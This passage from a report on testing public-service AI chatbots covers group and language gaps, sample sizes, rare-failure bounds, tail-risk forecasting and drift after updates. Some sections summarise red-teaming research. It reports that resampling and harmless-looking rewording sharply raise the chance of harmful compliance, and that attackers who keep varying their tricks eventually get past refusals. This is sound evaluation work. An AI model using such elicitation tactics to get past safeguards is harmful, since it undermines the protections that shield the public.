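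Chatbots that match keywords depend even more on wording. In Atlanta, a resident with a sidewalk problem had to call it a street problem before the city's chatbot would open a case. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2025) found this in 144 survey comments, which they combined with 16 interviews in *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact*. They did not compare groups, and their interview groups of nine White, four Black and three Asian people were too small to compare reliably.

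### Languages other than English

Many people have no chatbot available to them, so there is nothing to test. Researchers at Rutgers University checked the websites of the US food-assistance programme SNAP in all 50 states and six territories. Of the 56 sites, 11 had a chatbot, and four of those supported Spanish. The chatbots often misread nuanced questions, especially in Spanish, but the researchers coded features by hand and gave no accuracy rate. They also counted websites rather than people, so the study doesn't show what share of Spanish speakers the four chatbots could serve.

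A large language model can reply in dozens of languages without an official preparing the text. The Austrian chatbot answers in several languages from databases that exist only in German. An agency can therefore easily offer more languages, but the replies are hard to check because it may employ nobody who can read them.

Good results in English are a poor guide to results in other languages. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (2026) compared three leading models with people on comprehension questions in 12 languages. The models approached human accuracy in only two cases, GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian. All three scored low in Greek and Japanese, but none did best in English. Current models are stronger, but an agency still could not estimate accuracy in other languages by applying a fixed reduction to its English score.

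Immigration offices need such tests more than most public services, since many applicants do not share a language with the officials. Finland has an immigration chatbot, Kamu, which Zhou, Shen and colleagues mention in passing. None of the studies above tested an immigration assistant in applicants' own languages, so there is no accuracy figure from them for the people who may depend on it most.

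Such a test would put the same questions to the assistant in each language. People who speak the language and know the rules should write the questions, because automatic translation tends to produce tidy, standard prose. Legal terms are particularly difficult. "Indefinite leave to remain", the British permission to stay permanently, has no exact equivalent in many languages, so an applicant may use a word that could also mean a visa or a temporary permit. The assistant then has to find an English page and explain it in the applicant's language, and it can make mistakes when searching, interpreting the rule or translating. Bilingual specialists should mark the original reply, because an English translation might hide a mistake.

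Users who ask in languages other than English or Welsh also have less chance of catching errors. GOV.UK's text is in those two languages, as Majithia and colleagues note, so someone who asks in Dari gets a link to a page they may not be able to read.

### How many answers each group needs

Small groups supply few answers, and chance can easily hide or create a gap between them and everyone else. The usual formula for the number of answers needed from each of two groups is:

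n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true accuracy rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the tester an 80% chance of detecting a gap that really exists. For rates of 90% and 80%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01, or about 200. Smaller gaps need far more:

| True accuracy | Answers needed from each group | Random sample needed if one group is 5% of users |
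|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 200 | 4,000 |
| 90% and 85% | 680 | 13,600 |
| 90% and 88% | 3,800 | 76,000 |

In the app pilot of GOV.UK Chat, the team reviewed 1,338 questions. A group that asked 5% of them would have asked 67. If the assistant were right 80% of the time for this group and 90% for everyone else, comparing the 67 answers with the rest would detect the gap only about half the time. An observed accuracy of 80% on those 67 answers would be compatible with a true rate between 69% and 88%.

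Comparing a small group with all other users saves some effort. About 130 answers from the group are then enough to detect the ten-point gap, though getting that many from a random sample would take around 2,600 answers in total. It takes even less effort to seek out members of the group, collect as many answers as the test needs, and then weight each group by its share of users when calculating the overall average.

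Differences that affect people with a combination of circumstances are much harder to detect. If 5% of users have weak English and a tenth of those have a disability, the 1,338 questions would include about seven from people with both. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found their largest drops in this kind of overlap. Testing many groups also raises the risk of false alarms. An agency that makes ten separate comparisons has a roughly 40% chance of at least one, even if its assistant treats everyone alike.

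Identity swaps need fewer answers because they compare answers to the same question. Suppose changing the asker's stated identity turns a right answer into a wrong one for 11% of questions and a wrong answer into a right one for 1%. The gap is again ten points, but about 90 questions, each asked twice, would usually be enough to detect it. Testers can also write as many questions as they like, but a larger set still measures only the effect of the stated identity.

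Synthetic datasets can also supply many questions for each group. CitizenQuery-UK averages thousands for each of its personas' five age groups, but the personas' six traits can combine in 2,700 ways, which leaves only about eight questions per combination. The personas are also matched to their questions, so older personas may ask more about pensions. A comparison by age would then mix the effect of the asker's age with the difficulty of the subject. Testers could avoid this by giving the same question to several personas, which would make the test an identity swap.

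### When the agency does not know who is asking

Many public assistants collect no information about their users. GOV.UK Chat tells people not to enter personal details, which protects their privacy but means the agency can't group answers by users' age, disability or ethnicity. The agency can tell little about a user beyond the language of each message.

An employment service can test for differences between groups more easily when it has case files. AMS once had a system that predicted job seekers' chances of finding work, to help caseworkers decide who should get support. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* describes how researchers checked it for unequal treatment, using real data on young job seekers in Vienna. But the careers chatbot is open to anyone on the service's website, so its conversations can't be matched to case files.

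The agency could ask users about themselves after the chat, but those who reply may differ from those who don't. People worried about their immigration status, for example, have good reason not to answer.

Software could also guess the group from the writing. Apart from the privacy problem, wrong guesses would conceal the gap. Take a group that makes up 5% of users and gets right answers 80% of the time, while everyone else gets them 90% of the time. If the software labels four people in five correctly, whichever group they belong to, most of those whom it places in the small group do not belong there:

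| Of every 1,000 users | Placed in the small group | Placed among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Really in the small group | 40 | 10 |
| Really among everyone else | 190 | 760 |
| Measured accuracy | 88.3% | 89.9% |

The measured gap is under two points instead of ten, and an official who saw it might conclude that there was no problem.

An agency can avoid guessing people's circumstances by recruiting people who agree to state them. It could work with advice centres, disability organisations and migrant groups to find 200 people from each group that matters most, and ask them to bring their own questions. These recruits would still differ from people who never use an advice centre. Staff could also improve the recruits' wording by helping them, so the agency should let them type unaided. Simulated users can't replace these recruits, since the τ-bench simulation missed the gap between speakers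 of two American dialects.

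## Rare failures and questions nobody foresaw

Small groups of users are hard to measure because they supply few answers. Rare failures are harder still because a test may contain none, even when the testers know what to look for.

A larger test would eventually reveal such a failure. But if testers only add questions of the kinds they already have, they will never learn how the assistant handles a kind they didn't think of. Users asked America.gov about the 2020 election, for example, and realfood.gov, a US government nutrition site, also got questions its makers had apparently not planned for. An agency can estimate how common such questions will be, but it needs real questions and a different calculation.

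### The margin of error

A measured rate varies by chance from sample to sample, so testers report it with a confidence interval. The method behind a 95% interval produces a range that includes the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. For a rate p measured on n answers, the usual formula is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If GOV.UK Chat's 90% accuracy was measured on all 1,338 questions that the Government Digital Service reviewed in the app pilot, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,338), or about 1.6 percentage points either way. Halving that margin would require four times as many answers.

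The formula stops working for rare events. Three wrong deadlines in 1,338 answers is a rate of 0.22%, with a margin of 0.25 points, so the interval extends below zero. An exact calculation gives a range of about 0.05% to 0.65%, with the top 14 times the bottom. If the test found no wrong deadlines, the formula would give a margin of zero, as if the assistant could never make this mistake.

### When a test finds no failures

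If an assistant gives n test answers without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, a bound statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of n answers in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, and it is lower still at higher rates.

Suppose an assistant takes a million questions a year:

| Test answers, none with the failure | The true rate could be as high as | Failures a year at that rate |
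|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,338 | 1 in 450 | 2,200 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower or zero. A single failure in the test raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

A national service may receive more than a million questions a year. If one in a hundred of GOV.UK's 11 million weekly visitors asked one question a week, the service would receive 5.7 million a year. At that volume, a failure that never appeared in 1,338 test answers could still happen almost 13,000 times a year.

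Even a tiny rate of harmful replies matters in a service that answers many queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that takes a million queries a day and produces a harmful reply to one in a million. It would produce one harmful reply a day on average, with a 63% chance of at least one on any given day and a 99.9% chance over a week.

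### Attackers and other exceptions

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and that later use will resemble them. The rule gives a limit of about one in 170 (0.6%) for tricks against GOV.UK Chat, based on 508 blocked attempts. But people who try to trick a chatbot often repeat themselves and copy each other. If the 508 attempts were all variations on 20 tricks, they would be closer to 20 trials than 508, and the limit would be about 14%.

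Determined attackers violate the assumption more seriously because they learn from each refusal. An attacker who fails 500 times can keep changing the method until one works, then publish it, and anyone can then succeed on the first try. However many attempts are blocked, we can't use that number to put an upper limit on how often such attackers will succeed.

Ordinary failures can also share a cause. If an official page gives an old deadline for a tax, the assistant may repeat it to everyone who asks about that tax. The failure rate then depends on how many people ask, and a test can't measure it without questions that rely on that page.

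Marking errors also matter more when failures are rare. If the marker misses half of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles to 6/n. False alarms add work: if 30,000 answers contain three real failures and the marker wrongly flags one good answer in a hundred, experts would have to check about 300 flagged answers to find the three.

A test that asks each question once, in one wording, can easily miss a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five models with downloadable weights. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely reply. After 10,000 replies to each request, it had complied at least once with 74% of them. Harmless-looking rewording also changed the risk. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a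 19% chance when the same question was worded differently.

An agency can sometimes avoid a huge test by looking where the failure is likely. For replays, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting the results for the oversampling.

Suppose a mistake can occur only in messages about a death in the family, which make up 0.5% of all messages. If 3,000 such messages produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 for those messages and 5 in a million for all messages. A random sample of all messages would need 600,000 messages with no failures to give the same overall limit. The calculation depends on the mistake being confined to messages about a death in the family.

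### Extrapolating from the riskiest questions

A single reply shows only whether the assistant failed that time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure each question's "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces the bad behaviour. Testers can estimate this by asking the question many times and counting the bad replies.

Jones and colleagues then forecast how high this probability will be for the riskiest question in a much larger set:

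1. Estimate the elicitation probability p for each of m test questions.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and pair each with the share of questions that score at least as high, which is about 1/m for the highest, 2/m for the next, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line through the ten points: log(share) = aψ + b.
5. For n questions after launch, set the share to 1/n and solve for the score: ψ = −(log n + b) ÷ a. Then convert the score back into a probability.

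The straight line means that each tenfold increase in questions shrinks the number of zeros in the risk by the same proportion. Imagine that an agency tests 1,000 questions for one mistake. The tenth-riskiest produces it once in 10,000 replies (four zeros) and the riskiest once in 1,000 (three zeros). Another tenfold increase removes a quarter of the remaining zeros and leaves 2.25, which is about 1 in 180. This simplified version draws the line through two points instead of ten:

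| Number of questions | Risk from the riskiest one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 180 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 49 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 18 | forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases.

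Across all settings, the forecasts were still off by a factor of about 50 on average. If 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the others must have missed by a factor of roughly 3,000 or more on average. Most of the probabilities were so small that even these misses averaged less than two percentage points, but the difference could be noticeable in a service with millions of users.

The method assumes that test questions and later questions come from the same population and that users don't adapt to the assistant. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000 and used early versions of Claude that Anthropic has long since replaced.

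### Later tests of the method

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, using real messages that the WildChat collection marks as toxic. They forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. Their forecasts, based on 44 test messages, were too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecasts were least accurate, the true risk was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Forecasts were not consistently more accurate for larger models.

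Those figures show the method at its worst, with a very small test and the least favourable size for each model. When Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 messages to forecast the highest score among 50,000, the forecasts were on average too high for four of the five measures. Some measures have an upper limit, and the method extends a straight line past it. An agency therefore cannot correct the forecasts by always adding the same safety margin.

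Schwarzer and Niekum also explain why a forecast can be much too low. Suppose one question in 300 comes from people with an unusual immigration status, and the assistant handles these questions badly. A test of 44 questions has an 86% chance of containing none of them. The line then describes only the ordinary questions, but a service with thousands of users will receive the others too. A more complicated formula would not help, because the ordinary questions may contain no information about the unusual ones.

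Angell and colleagues had better results with a related forecast. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded versions of harmful requests to predict the highest risk among the rest, and their predictions were close to the true figures. But this test was easier because the larger set was only a little over twice the size of the smaller one, and the random split meant that versions of the same request would usually have appeared in both sets.

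To measure the elicitation probability of a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 replies, testers need thousands of replies to the same question. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by calculating the model's probability of producing one fixed sentence, but a wrong deadline can be worded in countless ways. Angell and colleagues instead altered the model to make harmful replies more common, then gave each reply less weight to compensate. If the altered model produces a reply 100 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one hundredth. This let them estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which an agency that rents a commercial model usually lacks.

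The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs no such access. It works in stages. For example, it can find the worst tenth of prompts, generate more like them, and find the worst tenth of those. Three stages reach a one-in-a-thousand event. But the researchers build the prompts from another model's vocabulary instead of people's questions, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often a behaviour will occur in real use.

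For a benefits office, the main obstacle may be marking the replies accurately. If the model that marks them wrongly flags 1% of good replies, every question will appear to have a risk of at least 1%, and the ten highest scores may reflect marking errors more than real danger. Experts would need to check the flagged replies before anyone fits a line to the scores.

### How many questions are of an unseen kind

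None of these methods can measure the risk from a kind of question that is missing from the test. But a pilot does contain evidence of how common such questions will be. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, based on work with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. The estimate is:

chance that the next question is of an unseen type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ number of questions

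Suppose that specialists sort the 2,000 questions from an invented pilot by type:

| Times a type appeared | Number of types | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 120 | 120 |
| Twice | 50 | 100 |
| 3 to 10 times | 80 | 400 |
| More than 10 times | 60 | 1,380 |
| Total | 310 | 2,000 |

The chance that the next question is of an unseen type is 120 ÷ 2,000, or 6%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. A service that receives a million questions a year would get about 60,000 of types that never came up in the pilot.

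This works because a question's type is missing from the other 1,999 pilot questions only if that type appeared exactly once. If the testers had set aside each question in turn, 120 of the 2,000 would have been of a type not found among the rest. *Forking* (2026) shows that the expected unseen share after n questions exactly equals the expected number of types seen once in n + 1 questions, divided by n + 1. In simulations with 100 types, *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) found that the estimate closely followed the true unseen share.

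The same reasoning applies to types that appeared only once in the pilot. Their estimated share of future questions equals the share of pilot questions whose type appeared twice. There were 50 such types, accounting for 100 questions, or 5%. Together with the 6% expected from unseen types, about 11% of future questions would be of types with at most one pilot example, far too few to measure accuracy for any of them.

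The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a type. If "Pension Credit" is one type, a large pilot will leave almost nothing unseen. If every combination of age, savings, partner and time abroad is a separate type, nearly every question will be unique and the estimate will approach 100%. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) met this problem in *Blind-Spot Mass* with data from wearable sensors. They started with 14 physical activities, and adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement produced 78 types. With still finer distinctions, about 95% of the data belonged to types with fewer than five examples.

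An agency should therefore settle its definition of a question type before it sees the questions. It could reasonably treat two questions as the same type if the same official rule decides both. Specialists may still disagree about particular questions, so it would help to have two specialists sort the same sample and compare the results.

The assistant may still handle an unseen type of question correctly, either by finding the right page and answering well or by declining when it should. The estimate gives the share of questions for which the agency has no evidence of success or failure. It also assumes that later users will draw their questions from the same range as the pilot's users, so it doesn't account for a benefit that Parliament creates after the pilot, or for attackers who deliberately look for gaps.

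Williams and colleagues faced a similar problem with new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their search would find any kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 replies. If so, and allowing for up to ten new kinds, they could almost rule out having missed one that occurs in more than about one reply in 35,000, because it would have appeared at least 20 times on average. In a pilot with 2,000 answers, the same calculation could rule out only kinds that affect at least 1% of answers.

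### Weighting by severity

So far every failure has counted the same, but a clumsy sentence costs the reader a few seconds, while a wrong deadline can cost a claimant months of benefit. An agency can give each kind of fault a weight, multiply it by the rate and add up the results. These figures are invented:

| Fault | Weight | Assistant A, per 10,000 answers | Assistant B, per 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
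| Clumsy but correct sentence | 1 | 800 | 300 |
| Missing useful fact | 5 | 600 | 400 |
| Wrong deadline | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Total faults | | 1,420 | 760 |
| Weighted total | | 5,800 | 8,300 |

Assistant B makes about half as many mistakes but does more harm by this measure. This ranking depends on the weights and would reverse if a wrong deadline counted less than 37.5. Officials should therefore choose the weights before they see the results, preferably with people who advise claimants, and publish the separate rates so that others can apply their own weights.

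Weighting also makes the score less certain because the worst faults are usually the rarest. In a test with 1,338 answers, Assistant A would state about three wrong deadlines and Assistant B about eight. Those eight answers would make up more than 70% of B's weighted total. A fault that never appears in the test adds nothing to the score, yet by the rule of three it could affect 1 answer in 450. If that fault had a weight of 1,000, it could add over 22,000 to either total, more than all the measured faults combined.

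Pal and colleagues propose a version of their measure that weights each poorly covered type by its consequences. Nobody can assign a weight to a question that no one has thought of, but the types that appeared only once provide some evidence here too. Suppose that nine of the 120 such types in the invented pilot concern something serious, such as a deadline or the right to stay in the country. The chance that the next question is both serious and of an unseen type is then about 9 ÷ 2,000, or 0.45%. With only nine cases, the true figure could be from roughly 0.2% to 0.9%, or 2,000 to 9,000 questions a year in a service that receives a million.

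## How long a forecast stays valid

A forecast uses results from the day of a test to predict how an assistant will behave in the months that follow. The fifth premise, that the system and the rules stay the same, can fail in four ways. The supplier may update or withdraw the language model, officials may edit the pages the assistant answers from, the law may change, or users may learn what the assistant can do and ask it different things.

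### Four kinds of change

A new model can score better on average and still get worse at particular questions. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examines "negative flips", which are answers that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose an old model answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly, and its successor fixes 60 mistakes but makes 30 new ones. The successor's score rises to 930, but its negative flip rate is 30 ÷ 900, or 3.3%. All 30 new mistakes might concern the same deadline. The study found no universal signal that predicts which answers will flip, so an agency has to rerun its test questions on the new model. It cannot avoid this by keeping the old model, because suppliers eventually retire old versions.

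New or corrected pages can also change the answers. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, observed this in a trial that began in February 2026. Its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about false claims just before publishing an article on each one, and again afterwards. All the models that had accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window corrected themselves after the article appeared. Grok and one Gemini model also corrected themselves about a fake picture of Earth from a space mission, but two other Gemini models repeated the mistake. Grok stopped repeating a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor. An assistant that answers only from official pages should follow a correction more reliably, but the agency still has to check that it does.

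When the law changes, a correct answer can become wrong even if the assistant and its pages stay the same. The test's answer key also goes out of date, so testers who rerun the questions with the old key will pass the outdated answer and fail the correct one.

Changes in who uses an assistant can make it look better than it is. If 800 of 1,000 users ask simple questions, which the assistant answers correctly 95% of the time, and 200 ask complicated ones, which it answers correctly 60% of the time, its overall accuracy is 88%. If half of the people with complicated questions then stop using it, accuracy among the remaining 900 users rises to 91%, although the assistant hasn't improved. Accuracy can also fall without the assistant getting worse, when people discover that it answers simple questions well and start to bring it harder ones.

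### Full Fact's daily questions

After its trial, Full Fact set up a benchmark to follow chatbots over time. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), its fact checkers and data scientists asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* gives the number of models as five. The team marked repeated answers to 22 questions by hand for factual accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratic questions. Some questions were simple and factual, while others concerned contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

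Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several also described rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in "a handful of cases", including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer. A handful of bad answers would be a tiny share of the total, which was about 7,700 if all 22 questions went to five models on each of 70 days. The problem is much larger if the "cases" are questions on which a model kept changing its answer.

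*A benchmark for AI to build trust*, from the charity Full Fact, defines a consistent model as one that gives materially the same answer over time and when people word the question differently. This measure combines sensitivity to wording, random variation and real change. A benefits office would also want some answers to change, because an assistant that still gives the old payment rate after an annual increase is consistent but wrong.

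For an agency, the lesson is that a single run of a small test is a poor guide. Suppose an assistant has a 90% chance of answering each of 22 questions correctly. Two runs could differ by up to about 18 percentage points by chance, even if nothing changes between them:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 22) ≈ 0.18

With 1,000 such questions, the figure falls below 3 points. It is even smaller if the assistant always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong.

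A large test gives a stable average, but one run is weak evidence about any single question. If the assistant gives the right claim deadline nine times out of ten, it will probably pass that question in the test, yet one person in ten who asks it will get a wrong date. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, a set of questions that people find easy, measures the share that a model answers correctly every time. The best model scored 92.4%, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

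### Telling random variation from real change

Take an assistant that gives a wrong deadline on Sunday and the right one on Monday. It may be choosing between two answers at random, or someone may have changed the model or corrected a page overnight. One answer a day cannot distinguish these explanations, but 20 answers a day usually can:

| What happened | Wrong answers on Sunday | Wrong answers on Monday |
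|---|---|---|
| Random variation only | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| A real change overnight | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Random variation and a real change | 10 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

A gap as large as the one in the last row would arise by chance about once in 70 comparisons. An agency that ran this check on 500 questions would get several false alarms, so it should repeat the test before acting on any gap it finds.

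*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for checking which brands chatbots recommend, expresses the same idea as a sum:

total variance = sampling + wording + model + version and time + interactions

"Sampling" is the randomness in how a model picks its words. If an agency asks one assistant the same questions each time, it removes the variation caused by wording and by differences between models. Repeated runs on the same day then measure only sampling, and any extra variation between days points to a change in the version or in something else over time. If the agency tested on only one day, that extra variation would look like noise.

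*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) used this design with five chatbot set-ups. Each scored the effects of 40 actions by American presidents on a scale from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days. Two runs of the same set-up on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points per action for Claude and Gemini, and by 0.55 for Mistral. Runs on consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more. Vasilyev attributes most of this increase to listing the actions in a new order each day, rather than to drift. Over the next 24 days the difference grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points, except for Mistral. An agency that rearranges or rewords its questions between tests could cause a similar increase and blame the supplier for it.

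The study also found three real changes that users could hardly have noticed in the interface. Mistral's answers shifted in the middle of the month, when the company changed its system, and stayed different. Claude Sonnet 5 gave a later knowledge cut-off date on several days, and its scores changed on exactly those days. Claude Opus 5 gave much more neutral scores on five days in the week before its successor came out. A test on one random day of the month would have had a one-in-six chance of catching this change.

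Vasilyev used the chatbots' public interfaces. An agency that rents a model can often specify a version, but this gives less protection against changes than it seems to. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the same database code on two days. The code passed every test on the first day and failed one on the second, which the researchers took as a sign of unannounced changes to the supplier's infrastructure. But one pass and one failure could also be chance, because identical prompts don't always produce identical answers, even when testers fix the setting that controls randomness (Nicholson, 2026, *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*).

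Repeated runs can reliably detect only changes above a certain size. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test for shifts in traits such as self-interest. It starts with a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. The samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points but by only 0.6 on average, presumably because gaps in opposite directions cancelled out. With 30 base questions, the smallest shift the test could detect was about 3 points in a model that gave the desired answer 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points in models whose answers varied more. An agency can run a null test on its own assistant before an update and treat any later gap of the same size as noise.

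### Questions about new rules

A forecast is most likely to be wrong just after a rule changes, when more people are likely to ask about the new rule and models have had less chance to learn it. SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, provides a partial test. HR1, a federal law of 2025, changed which immigrants can receive SNAP and who is exempt from its work requirements. Vals AI reports that in Public Benefits Bench, models scored lower on average on questions about these changes. On questions about citizenship and immigration status, they averaged almost seven points below their score for the whole benchmark.

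Work requirements were an exception. Vals AI places questions about exemptions from these requirements in the upper half, and the wider topic averaged 59.6%, close to the overall figure. Vals AI suspects that models learned these rules from extensive public discussion, while the immigration changes got less attention. If so, an agency should worry most about new rules that few people write about, such as a change that affects one type of visa.

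The evidence is thin, because the immigration average comes from only six questions and the rules on immigrants' eligibility may already have been harder than other rules before 2025. To separate the effects of novelty and difficulty, testers would need equally complicated questions about rules that had not changed.

Two sources outside benefits also suggest that AI assistants make more mistakes when facts change. *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones*, from Search Engine World, a trade site for search marketers, reports that assistants were almost always right about commercial facts that had stayed the same, but wrong roughly one time in six when a fact had recently changed. These were facts such as prices and company leaders, not legal rules. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting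 were incomplete or outdated. That figure combines the two faults, so it doesn't show how many errors came from changes in the rules.

An overall score can hide the effect, as it can with small groups of users. If accuracy is 60% on the 5% of questions about a new rule and 90% on the rest, the average is still 88.5%.

### When the Canadian chatbot tripled its pages

The Canada Revenue Agency reported that its chatbot was "approximately 90%" accurate, but that figure may date from before the chatbot grew from 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000. If so, it may no longer be a usable forecast.

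The number of pages does not settle this, because people may seldom ask about the new ones. Suppose the chatbot still gets 90% of questions about the old pages right and nobody has tested it on the new ones:

| Share of questions that need the new pages | Lowest possible overall accuracy | Highest possible overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 87.3% | 90.3% |
| 30% | 63% | 93% |

If new questions make up 3% of the total, the old score remains a fair forecast. At 30%, the agency could promise 85% accuracy overall only if it knew that the chatbot answered at least 73% of the new questions correctly. The agency told Parliament that the larger chatbot would serve businesses and trusts as well as individuals, so the share of new questions was probably not negligible.

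Adding pages can also make correct answers wrong. A person who asks "When is my return due?" may now get the deadline for a trust or a corporation, because more pages match the question. The agency could check for this by asking both versions its old questions and counting how often they used different pages or gave different answers. If hardly any answers changed, the old score would still hold for the old topics, and only the new topics would need testing.

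Changing one number on an existing page can affect a forecast more than adding 12,000 new pages. If an official corrects the savings limit on a page that supplies a tenth of all answers, the earlier test no longer covers those answers.

### Keeping a forecast current

The easiest precaution is to date the forecast. An agency can state which months it covers, which model and instructions it tested, when it copied the official pages and which year's rules the markers applied. British benefit rates usually change in April, so a forecast for March to May has to include a test with the new rates or stop at the end of March. Governing's *AI Is the New Front Door to Government. The Bots Need Help*, a commentary by Andrew Merluzzi, proposes that officials add "last updated" lines and notes on what has changed to their pages. Testers could use these to see which answers to check again. Readers can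 see from the date that a forecast may be old, but not whether the assistant has got worse.

To find that out, the agency can rerun a fixed set of questions whenever it changes the model, the instructions or an important page. It should score serious topics separately, since *Test Before You Deploy* found regressions between versions of Claude that an overall score would miss. Marking is the main expense, because with 500 questions and five runs of each, experts would have to read 2,500 answers, which takes 125 hours at three minutes each. They could save time by reading only the answers that software flags as different from an approved version, but software that compares wording may treat "within 30 days" and "within 90 days" as nearly identical.

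A fixed set of test questions becomes less useful over time. Engineers who see the same questions every month will fix those answers first, so the score can rise while answers to other questions stay the same. The agency can reduce this problem by keeping some questions secret from the engineers. It still has to update the answer key when the law changes and add recent questions from users. It should report scores on the original questions separately so that they remain comparable from month to month. It also needs to run a small test every day to catch changes that the supplier doesn't announce.

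Expiry conditions specify in advance when officials must stop relying on a forecast. For example, a forecast could lapse after six months, or earlier if any of these happens:

- the supplier replaces the model;
- officials change pages that supply more than 5% of answers;
- a new rule takes effect on a topic the forecast covers;
- more than 10% of recent questions are of types missing from the test.

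These thresholds are illustrative, and an agency would have to justify its own. Strict thresholds could make a forecast lapse every week on a large government website, while loose ones would keep it valid despite serious changes. Officials also need a plan for when a forecast lapses, such as having the assistant link to the official page instead of answering until they finish a new test. This protects people from untested answers, but some would lose help they had been getting.

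In gradual exposure, the agency gives the new version to 1% of users, has experts mark a random sample of its answers, and expands access only if the results are good enough. Suppose the agency forecasts that 5% of answers will be wrong. It could have experts mark 200 answers and stop the release if 17 or more are wrong. This rule would stop the release needlessly about 2% of the time if the forecast is right, and would stop it about 80% of the time if the true error rate is 10%. Repeating the check at ten stages would raise the risk of a needless stop to roughly one in five, so the agency should set the limits for all the stages together.

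The agency should also keep a random group of users on the old version for comparison. If errors rise equally in both groups, the cause is probably a change in the law, the pages or the questions, not the new model. Running two versions costs more, and some citizens will receive worse answers before the agency stops the release. The method can also miss rare or seasonal mistakes, since a release in July won't show how the assistant performs in the week before a January tax deadline.

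## Launches that went wrong and what testing had shown

An agency that releases an assistant gradually can find its faults while only a few citizens are using it. New York City and the White House opened theirs to everyone, and reporters soon published answers that embarrassed the people in charge. Unless the agency ran a reasonable test and the test gave no warning, a launch like these doesn't show that tests are unable to predict how an assistant will behave.

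### Four ways to miss a failure

In the broadest sense, a pre-launch assessment misses any failure that it doesn't prevent from reaching the public. Suppose a benefits assistant gives widows the wrong deadline for claiming a payment. Testers may have asked about the deadline once and happened to get the right answer, or they may not have asked about bereavement at all. Or they may have reported the error to a manager who launched the assistant anyway. If the agency publishes nothing about its tests, outsiders can't tell which of these happened.

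| Category | What happened before launch | What would prove it | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested and not seen | Testers tried this kind of question, but the fault did not appear or the markers passed it | The test's questions, answers and marks | More answers to each question, or better marking |
| Never tested | Nobody tried this kind of question | A list of test questions without it | Questions from real users |
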